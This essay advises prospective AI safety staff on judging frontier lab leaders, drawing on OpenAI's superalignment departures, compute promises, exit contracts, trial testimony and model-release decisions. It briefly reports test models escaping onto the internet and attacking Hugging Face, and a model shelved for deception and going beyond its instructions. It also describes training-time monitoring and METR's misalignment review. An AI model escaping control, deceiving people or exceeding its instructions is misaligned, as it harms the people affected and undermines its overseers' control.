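# Judging a frontier AI lab's leaders before deciding to work there

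## The advice and the OpenAI departures behind it

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and each has a safety team that works to reduce the dangers of the company's models. People who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe often apply to join such a team. Some of those who advise them recommend examining the leadership's record before accepting a job. The leadership here means the executives and directors who decide spending, releases, staffing and contracts. On this view, a good safety team isn't enough, because the leadership sets its budget.

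Advisers usually ask whether the applicant trusts the leaders, which covers at least three things: whether leaders tell staff and the public the truth, whether they care about the risks that worry the applicant, and whether they keep commitments even when that means losing money, time or a lead over competitors. Leaders can have one of these qualities without the others. An executive who thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown, and says so in public, is honest but unconcerned. Another might worry a great deal about the risks and still move computing power away from safety research the month a rival releases a better model.

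80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work, lists many reasons to join a lab. Safety researchers inside a lab get stronger models to study, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would outside. Staff who write a lab's release policies have access to the people who must follow them. Security staff can stop thieves from copying a dangerous model. A few years at a lab also teaches people a lot and looks good on a CV. The main reason against joining is that most jobs at a lab, whatever the employee's motives, help to build more powerful AI sooner, which leaves everyone less time to make it safe.

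### Spring 2024

OpenAI formed its superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend). William Saunders, a member of the team, resigned on 15 February 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April. On 14 May Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He praised his colleagues and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike resigned at almost the same time in a two-word post.

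Leike gave his reasons on X on Friday 17 May, the day after his last day at work. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about "the company's core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring and alignment among the neglected subjects. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Newspapers picked up his line that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was about what the leaders cared about most. He did not accuse anyone of lying or name Sam Altman, the chief executive.

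The same day, Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team and would fold its work into broader research. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company reassigned the roughly 25 people left on the team.

Altman first answered with a short post agreeing that there was "a lot more to do". Within three days, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed with a longer joint statement. They thanked Leike and said the company had warned the world about the risks, called early for international governance, and adopted a framework for testing models for catastrophic dangers. They said they would accept delaying a release if a model did not meet their safety bar. They also described how they thought safety research should proceed, which Kahn read as favouring tests on models already in development over theoretical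 work on future ones. Someone could hold their side of this real disagreement about method in good faith, but they did not mention the computing power.

Kokotajlo spoke more directly about the leaders, telling Vox that he had slowly stopped trusting them and "their ability to responsibly handle AGI", AGI being artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do most economically valuable work. ("Ability" goes beyond the three meanings above, since leaders can be honest and worried and still not be capable of the job.) He had joined in 2022 hoping that the company would grow more careful as it got closer to AGI. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, a longer interview with Goldman (2024) that August, he said his doubts began before November 2023, when the board fired Altman and soon took him back. The removal of three safety-minded directors afterwards "sort of sealed the deal". He thought Altman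 and Brockman had been consolidating power since then, though he acknowledged that he couldn't see what went on behind the scenes. He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what they could publish.

By Kokotajlo's count, about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained at OpenAI. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" and could only guess at most of their reasons. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was proud of its safety record and thought rigorous debate about the risks crucial. Goldman also cites prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, who think the AI safety community exaggerates the threat to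 humanity. Applicants who agree with them will find the departures less alarming, but for those who take the threat seriously, it matters that insiders with the same worry stopped believing the leadership would act on it. Kokotajlo did not regret joining and thought he had probably made a positive difference, but he wished he had left sooner.

### The promise of 20%

The quarrel over computing power concerns a public commitment OpenAI made in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. Compute is processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, and AI researchers need it to run large experiments. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). *OpenAI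 #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an interview in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team, called the promise a key part of recruiting many people and said that OpenAI broke it.

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI reset its computing budgets every quarter, and the team's share was small. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but higher-ups routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team did publish some work, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. Most of the sources thought things got worse after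 November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, its only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments about capacity. One disagreed and said the problem had been there from the start.

Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew, they put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

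OpenAI's promise was worded too loosely for anyone to have proved a literal breach in May 2024. "Secured to date" fixes the baseline at July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's capacity as it bought more chips. The timing was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. On that last reading, the New Yorker's figure is on schedule, and OpenAI would have to supply the missing 14 to 17 percentage points in the final year, which ends in July 2027.

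It is also unclear who was meant to get the capacity. Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not one team, and that the company was still keeping it. The original announcement partly supports the first claim, since OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the announcement opened by presenting the new team and the 20% as one effort, and people evidently took jobs on that understanding.

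Kahn's sources were anonymous, and most of them supported Leike's account. They had reason to hide their names, because under OpenAI's exit contracts, anyone who criticised the company could lose vested equity (shares already earned). OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Still, the sources agree on the main point, and later reporting fits it. It is fairly safe to conclude that the superalignment team got a small fraction of the computing capacity its members expected, and that executives refused requests for more when the team's total was still far below the promised limit. It is much less clear whether the leaders meant to mislead anyone in July 2023. Even on the most charitable reading, OpenAI's record on keeping burdensome commitments looks bad, because it dissolved the team ten months into a four-year project, before providing most of the promised capacity.

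### How the career advice changed

In June 2023, a month before the promise, 80,000 Hours published the first version of its guide. The guide described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety", and called it plausible that any or all of them were managing the balance between success and caution. 80,000 Hours hedged this heavily ("we're not really sure"), declined to recommend one lab over another, and asked readers to form their own views on whether a company was a force for good. For a related article, it had asked 22 well-informed people about taking jobs that advance AI capabilities, and the eleven who answered disagreed with one another.

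80,000 Hours rewrote the guide substantially in August 2024. The reassuring phrase is gone. The guide now tells readers to look into a company themselves, and to ask whether they trust its "actions and leadership" enough to want to help it succeed. The organisation lists specific worries about OpenAI, including the missing computing power and the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. It suggests looking at large expenditures and corporate deals rather than at statements, and warns that current employees, however sincere, are a biased sample. So the duty to investigate was already there in 2023; what changed is that the leaders became an explicit object of it and one company lost the benefit of the doubt. (80,000 Hours has a tie of its own to declare, and does so in a note: a cofounder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.)

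In the revised guide, 80,000 Hours also says that how much trust matters depends on the job. It recommends against capabilities work, and against business, marketing, fundraising and most other roles that mainly help the company succeed, unless one trusts the leadership and structures enough to feel "awesome" about them. But it guesses that securing powerful models against theft is useful no matter how irresponsible the company is.

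The same distinction had already caused an argument in mid-2024, when a member of an online AI safety forum called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether. The poster argued that OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless, that two waves of safety staff had now left it (the first, in 2021, went on to found Anthropic), and that a job board should not send newcomers there. The poster allowed that some individuals might still do good at OpenAI, but only if they were unusually skilled at keeping their own judgement under pressure, which a public listing can't select for. Altman's actual departure might restore the poster's confidence, but a new safety team or new pledges would not.

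The person who ran the board replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's willingness to put existential safety first, meaning the prevention of disasters that could end humanity. He had already cut the listings to information security and direct safety work, a small part of what the company advertised. Even as late as February 2024, a colleague had defended listing non-safety roles at labs as the best career step for some readers. But the person running the board would not remove the rest, and said that a listing was not an endorsement. He argued that even a reckless company would want to stop its models leaking to competitors, and that the world would be better off if they didn't leak. He thought the safety jobs were worth filling too, even if the people in them lacked political power and came second to capabilities work.

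Critics answered that readers would take a listing as an endorsement, whatever the board's operators intended. They also asked how outsiders could tell a real safety job from capabilities work labeled as safety. One participant doubted that OpenAI would openly order a safety researcher to do capabilities work, but expected steady pressure to take on borderline tasks, until the researcher was asking whether the work could ever help safety instead of how much it would. Another thought this fear was exaggerated, and said that people who joined to do alignment research had almost never ended up on product work against their will. Both sides distrusted OpenAI's leaders by this point, but they disagreed about how much a safety employee could still accomplish under bad leadership.

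### Untrustworthy leaders and bad policies

Richard Ngo, a governance researcher at OpenAI since 2021, resigned in November 2024. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reports his message to colleagues, in which he wrote that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to believe that his work at OpenAI "would benefit the world long-term". He had enjoyed his time there, and Data Center Dynamics quotes him as saying that the decision had "no single main driver".

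A sharper version of the thought appeared a few months later in the comments on *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), a post about safety-minded staff at a lab that mostly disregards their concerns. Commenters were arguing over whether people had left OpenAI because of its safety policies, and over how to read "Richard's message" in particular. A former employee, apparently Ngo himself, replied that the leadership's untrustworthiness had been a significant factor in his leaving, but bad safety policies had not.

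He wrote that it is currently very hard to know which safety policies a lab ought to have. He thought many of the policies that he and other safety advocates had pushed for were mostly for show, or useful chiefly as costly signals, actions that reveal a leader's priorities because they give up money, speed or power. He wanted OpenAI to have better security, but wrote that if that had been his reason for leaving, he would first have tried harder to find out what security it already had and raised specific objections inside the company. He saw the non-disparagement agreements, in which departing staff promised not to criticise OpenAI, more as a matter of how the lab was governed, though he granted that a rule against them could reasonably count as a safety policy. Comparing labs' published safety policies would not have revealed what troubled him.

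## How leaders affect what an employee's work achieves

A safety researcher can find a flaw in a model and work out how to fix it. Executives then decide whether the company pays for the fix, tells anyone else about it, or holds the model back in the meantime. The same work can therefore achieve a lot under one set of leaders and almost nothing under another, though leaders' decisions matter much more in some jobs than in others.

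### Decisions that leaders control

Teams inside a lab compete for resources, according to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team. Fortune (2026) reports that the established labs often complain that they lack the data centre capacity for exploratory research. An executive who gives chips to a safety team therefore usually has to take them from someone else. If the executive refuses, a project can stall, as some of the superalignment team's projects did. Headcount matters too, because a team with no engineers to spare may show that a method works but never get it into the company's training system.

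Leaders can also extend the reach of safety work. Someone who invents a good way to detect suspicious model behavior needs executives willing to pay to use it widely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that checks every token (a word or piece of a word) a model produces during training and testing, and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI used to monitor mainly the training runs it considered riskiest, but now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all testing in which its stronger models use tools. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, a figure unrelated to its 2023 promise.

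Leaders decide whether a team continues, and OpenAI has disbanded several since its superalignment team. In October 2024 Miles Brundage said the company was disbanding his AGI Readiness team and distributing its staff among other teams, Fortune (2024) reported. Early in 2026 OpenAI did the same with its seven-person mission alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company had created that team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left.

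When leaders disband a team, its members keep their skills and often their jobs, but they may lose a half-finished project, or a manager senior enough to get a warning heard. Outsiders can find it hard to tell how much was lost. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and gave the work to senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI denies disbanding it and says that leaders for each type of risk report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes the worry that no single team now has an overview of the risks. It also gives the argument for the change, which is that people file a central team's warnings and forget them, whereas a risk specialist who sits with the engineers can affect the model while they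 are building it. A specialist could gain or lose influence by moving, depending on whether the engineers' managers have to listen.

Leaders' rules on publication affect how many companies can use a finding. Published safety research may help every frontier lab, while unpublished research can still make one lab's models safer. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post sceptical of lab jobs, says that a binding agreement may stop researchers from taking an important discovery with them when they leave. The rules can differ between teams at one company. At Anthropic, the team that studies the inner workings of models generally doesn't discuss unpublished research or collaborate with outsiders, while the alignment science team works with them more freely.

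Some secrecy protects dangerous or commercially valuable details, but leaders can also hold back a finding because it is embarrassing. Four anonymous sources told Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI might damage the economy, and that this contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. The dispute was about economic research, but leaders could also be reluctant to publish a safety researcher's unwelcome results.

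People who test models before release depend especially heavily on leaders. If a model is going to ship on the planned date whatever they find, their tests can at best improve the safeguards around it. In 2024, sources told Fortune that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch, which can't have left much time to fix problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now prohibits deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold still takes "a holistic judgment", which gives discretion to leaders who want to launch.

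OpenAI's leaders slowed down in the summer of 2026. Models the company was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Early tests then suggested that the unreleased Astra model might be able to carry out critically dangerous cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company released GPT-6 Astra in early September after extra safety testing. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) cites a statement in which Jain explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions.

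So OpenAI's testers could stop a launch, at least when the results were alarming enough. Yet within a week David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained in the Atlantic why he had quit. He thought rushing from one launch to the next left too little time for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Leaders can cancel a launch over an obvious danger and still set a schedule that makes testers miss a subtle one. Anthropic insisted in August that its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. The lack of a pause doesn't show whether its leaders were right or overconfident.

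Finally, the job itself can change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for safety roles towards other roles before hiring them. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that managers may later move a researcher to projects that are good for publicity but do little for safety, and that the researcher may not notice at the time. Some moves don't make safety a lower priority. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness, and about five months later he switched to studying AI that improves itself. The Next Web calls this a narrower brief and probably a harder one. The new work may be more important, but someone who had joined to oversee the full range of risks would have lost that job within half a year.

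### Why some jobs depend on leaders more than others

Security work depends least on a lab's leaders, since a stolen model is dangerous whoever built it. But security staff still need some support from executives. OpenAI said that isolating its research systems after the Hugging Face attack caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and less patient executives could have refused to isolate them.

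Communications staff are in the opposite position, because they make the company more persuasive whether it is lobbying for sensible rules or playing down a danger. 80,000 Hours points out that an irresponsible company can do harm beyond its own products by making disregard for security and standards seem normal across the industry. The effect of most of the other jobs that 80,000 Hours, in its guide, recommends only to people who trust the leadership also depends on the company's direction. There are exceptions, such as an operations job that helps a safety team coordinate with the rest of the company.

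Other labs can use a company's alignment research if the company publishes it, but the company can also use it to make a better product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This made models both easier to control and more useful, so it arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree about which research does. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no lab has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds by much.

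### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula makes these differences easier to compare:

V = B[k + (1 − k)p] − C

V is the value of taking the job. B is the benefit if the company makes full use of the work, and k is the share of B that doesn't depend on leaders. The remaining share, 1 − k, comes only if leaders act on the work when doing so requires a sacrifice, and p is the chance that they will. C is the harm from helping the company build powerful AI sooner. All the numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

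| Job | B | k | C | V if p = 0.2 | V if p = 0.8 | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 6.4 | 7.6 | none needed |
| Alignment research | 10 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.6 | about 0.14 |
| Communications | 6 | 0 | 4 | −2.8 | 0.8 | about 0.67 |

For alignment research under bad leaders, V is 10 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) − 4, or 0.4. The break-even point, where V is zero, is p = (C/B − k)/(1 − k). Security work has no break-even point because it is worth 6 even if leaders never do anything that requires a sacrifice. Communications work breaks even if leaders act well about two times in three.

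The alignment researcher's job needs only slightly trustworthy leaders to break even, but it gains more than the other two jobs from very trustworthy ones. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 4.2 to the value of the research job, 3.6 to the communications job and 1.2 to the security job. Someone who asks only whether a research job does more good than harm will miss most of the leaders' effect on its value.

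The formula treats C as fixed, which favors bad leaders, because reckless executives are likely to do more damage with whatever help they get. If C for the alignment job rises from 4 to 5 when p is 0.2, V falls from 0.4 to −0.6, while V for the security job would stay well above zero after the same increase. Leaders also have some control over k. If they stop the alignment team from publishing and k drops from 0.3 to 0.1, V is −1.2 with p at 0.2 and C back at 4.

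The value of p also varies from one decision to another. OpenAI executives turned down the superalignment team's requests for computing power, but the company also cancelled a launch in 2026, so an applicant should estimate p for the decisions that matter to the job. It can also change after the person joins, because executives leave or competition gets fiercer. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the alignment job loses more than nine-tenths of its value. The employee may be slow to notice, since people's views tend to drift towards those of their colleagues, and slow to leave, since shares that vest over several years reward staying. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends and savings outside the company so that they can still quit.

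The largest omission is the other job the applicant could have taken. Government institutes, nonprofits and universities also do safety work, usually with less risk of speeding up AI, though often with worse access to the models. If the best alternative is worth 3, security work at the lab is still better under any leaders. Alignment research is worth choosing only if p is at least 0.57, rather than 0.14, and communications work can't beat the alternative even if p is 1. The leaders' record may therefore determine whether a strong applicant with good offers elsewhere should take the lab job, even when that job would do some good.

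### If someone else would take the job anyway

Labs get far more applicants than they can hire, but 80,000 Hours is unconvinced by people who say that taking a harmful job hardly matters because the next applicant would do the same work. Hiring is imperfect, but an offer is some evidence that the person would do the job better than the runner-up, which is bad if the job is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, so hiring another good candidate probably increases the total work done. 80,000 Hours considers replaceability too hard to estimate to carry much weight.

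The same argument applies to good jobs, since a person who takes a security post adds little protection if an equally able runner-up would have filled it, just as a replaceable communications officer adds little harm. In the invented example, if the runner-up would achieve half as much in the security job, the applicant's own contribution under bad leaders falls from 6.4 to 3.2, barely more than the alternative worth 3. If applicants were completely replaceable, taking any lab job would add nothing, which could excuse taking a harmful job but wouldn't make it a better choice than useful work elsewhere.

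One adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours offers a version of the argument that avoids this problem. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person working on capabilities would add roughly one part in 6,000, while the experience might make that person far more useful to safety later. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule this out, but it worries that people can use such reasoning to justify unethical acts, and it generally recommends looking for the experience elsewhere. It also argues that people who believe a job is harmful have a strong common-sense moral reason not to do it themselves, regardless of who else would apply.

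## What an outsider can learn about a lab's leaders

An applicant can't directly observe how likely a lab's leaders are to act on safety work when doing so requires them to give something up. Much of the indirect evidence concerns OpenAI, which has had a trial and more leaks and public departures than its competitors. Worse conduct may explain some of that difference, but outsiders have also seen more of OpenAI than of the other labs.

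### Exit contracts

A company's contracts are good evidence of how it treats people once it no longer needs their goodwill, because its lawyers write them to be used, not to impress applicants.

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity. Employees in Silicon Valley usually regard vested equity as theirs, like salary they have already received. But OpenAI was a private company, so its staff generally had to wait for it to organise a sale, known as a tender offer, before they could cash out.

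OpenAI gave departing employees a general release, a document giving up legal claims against the company. Under OpenAI's equity documents, anyone who didn't sign a release within 60 days would lose their vested shares. The release also included a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces a clause that made anyone who broke these promises liable for all damages OpenAI might incur.

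Short deadlines added to the pressure. Vox reviewed two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the original deadline. Another employee, who wanted two more weeks, learned by email that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". A third declined the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him that if he didn't sign, he couldn't take part in future tender offers. He would still own his shares but might be unable to sell them.

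Kokotajlo had lost confidence in the leaders and refused to sign the agreement, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He still had to protect OpenAI's confidential information, but he could tell people what refusing involved. His willingness to give up that much shows that he meant his criticism, though he could still have been wrong about the leaders.

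Altman responded on 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have existed. He wrote of the threat to departing staff, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

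Four days later, Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity on 10 April 2023, and several passages in them gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' shares or stop them selling. Kwon had signed a letter setting out the 60-day rule. OpenAI didn't answer when Vox asked about the apparent contradiction. Altman may not have read the passages, since chief executives sign many long documents, but then he approved highly unusual terms affecting his employees' pay without knowing what they were. Either way, an applicant has reason for concern, about Altman's honesty if he knew the terms and about his care if he didn't.

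OpenAI then removed the ban on criticism from its standard papers and said it would release former staff, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. But one former employee wrote in the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, although he could now criticise the company, he apparently still couldn't admit the agreement had existed. He asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning it.

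Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements and required at least some people to keep them secret. After a critic made this public in mid-2024, an Anthropic cofounder said the company had routinely put such terms into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. Anthropic never tied them to vested equity, so someone who refused would typically give up severance pay, which is much less than several years' worth of shares. The cofounder said that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

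The cofounder also said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it, but that the cofounder might not have known. Anthropic then clarified that it did not deny having offered confidential agreements, and released this person completely. Anthropic's threat was far milder than OpenAI's, but the secrecy was similar, and Anthropic explained itself only after outsiders pressed it. An applicant who doubts Altman's claim of ignorance should examine the cofounder's account just as closely, though nobody has produced a document that the cofounder signed.

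Secret non-disparagement agreements make former employees' silence hard to interpret. Suppose that 100 people leave a lab and 50 of them distrust its leaders. If 20 of those 50 would normally speak up, 30 of the 80 who stay silent distrust the leaders, or 38%. If a contract means that only two speak up, 48 of the 98 who stay silent distrust the leaders, or 49%. That is so close to the 50% among everyone who left that an applicant learns almost nothing from any one person's silence. At OpenAI, more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*.

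Scrapping the contracts only partly solves the problem. In the same discussion, a former OpenAI employee working at METR wrote that other pressures did more than the contracts to prevent criticism. Ordinary confidentiality agreements cover most of what people see at work. Labs can also become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers would also rather look neutral than join a campaign.

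### Testimony about the firing of Altman

In 2023, Altman told an interviewer, "The board can fire me. I think that's important," as Piper recalled. OpenAI's board did fire him that November, saying only that he "was not consistently candid" with it, but it couldn't keep him out. Much of the company threatened to leave, and he was back in less than a week.

The public learned more about the directors' reasons in April and May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk, an OpenAI cofounder who now runs a competing AI business, argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission to enrich themselves. His motives are open to question, but his lawyers could make people who had previously said little answer under oath.

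Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he wrote it up in a 52-page document at the board's request. He also confirmed that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another. Sutskever voted to remove Altman and then signed a letter supporting his return. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed it to try to save the company from destruction, which suggests he was not retracting his accusations. Sutskever has financial interests on both sides, since he owns about $7 billion of OpenAI shares and founded a rival company.

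Murati's testimony bears most directly on safety. She said Altman once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When a lawyer asked whether she had thought Altman honest by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and said, "Not always." The Standard also describes a memo she wrote to Altman in September 2022, complaining of "constant panic" and of doing everything fast. She wrote it more than a year before the firing, so it wasn't written with hindsight, but it criticises his management, not his honesty. Murati now runs a competing lab, and she and Sutskever had long discussed removing Altman, so they aren't fully independent witnesses.

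Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, described "a pattern of behavior", rather than a single cause, involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. This matters to an applicant because directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know and can't do much to restrain him if he misleads them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, also gave testimony suggesting that OpenAI wasn't properly fulfilling its mission.

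Other witnesses defended Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* reports that Bret Taylor, the board's chair, called him "forthright". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers had pointed to OpenAI's business with companies Altman had a stake in, including the fusion company Helion and the chip company Cerebras. Taylor said Altman had disclosed his conflicts to the board, and Altman said he generally stayed out of decisions where he might have a conflict. Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

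Taylor joined the board after the crisis, so he can say more about Altman's later conduct than about what the previous directors experienced. Achiam spoke only about his own dealings with Altman. Their accounts and those of Murati and Sutskever could all be right, because a leader may be candid with some colleagues and mislead others.

The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the case, and that Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. The jury never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, and it didn't need to decide whether Altman was honest. An applicant can still give weight to the sworn testimony of several people who worked closely with Altman that they hadn't been able to rely on his word. The leaders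 of Anthropic and Google DeepMind haven't faced a comparable trial, so the lack of similar testimony against them is only weak evidence that they are more honest.

### Promises and costly decisions

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is better evidence of its leaders' priorities than a pledge would be, because they gave up a planned launch. But executives who cared only about customers might also have held it back, since a model that deceives users and goes beyond its instructions is a bad product. The sacrifice was also limited, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision does show that the leaders could learn of bad test results and change their plans in response. It would be stronger evidence of their priorities if customers had wanted the model and the danger had fallen on other people.

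Anthropic made a more ambitious promise and later withdrew it. In the first version of its responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, it committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, leaving out some threats from sophisticated insiders. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors didn't. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. It promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals instead.

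Anthropic may be right about that, but it could have foreseen fierce competition in 2023, when the stricter promise was good for its reputation. Applicants should therefore trust its current policy less, since the company can revise that too. Anthropic did at least publish and explain the change. OpenAI had given itself room in April 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. So an applicant can't learn much from either company's written policy about what its leaders would do if caution meant falling behind.

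Google DeepMind's record includes a smaller promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google joined other companies in promising to be open about how they test their models for severe risks. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety results. Google said the release was experimental, and it published a short model card about three weeks later and more detail after that. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaking its word. Publishing a report on time is much easier than cancelling a launch, so doing it would have proved little about the leaders, but failing to do it is a mildly bad sign.

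### Outside reviewers and insiders

Outside reviewers can check some of what a company says about itself. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that people hadn't intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

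That last finding should worry anyone who planned to judge Anthropic by its published reports. But Anthropic let METR see the unflattering material and publish its criticism, which leaders with more to hide might have refused. The review assesses models and safeguards, so it gives an applicant only indirect evidence of what the leaders would sacrifice.

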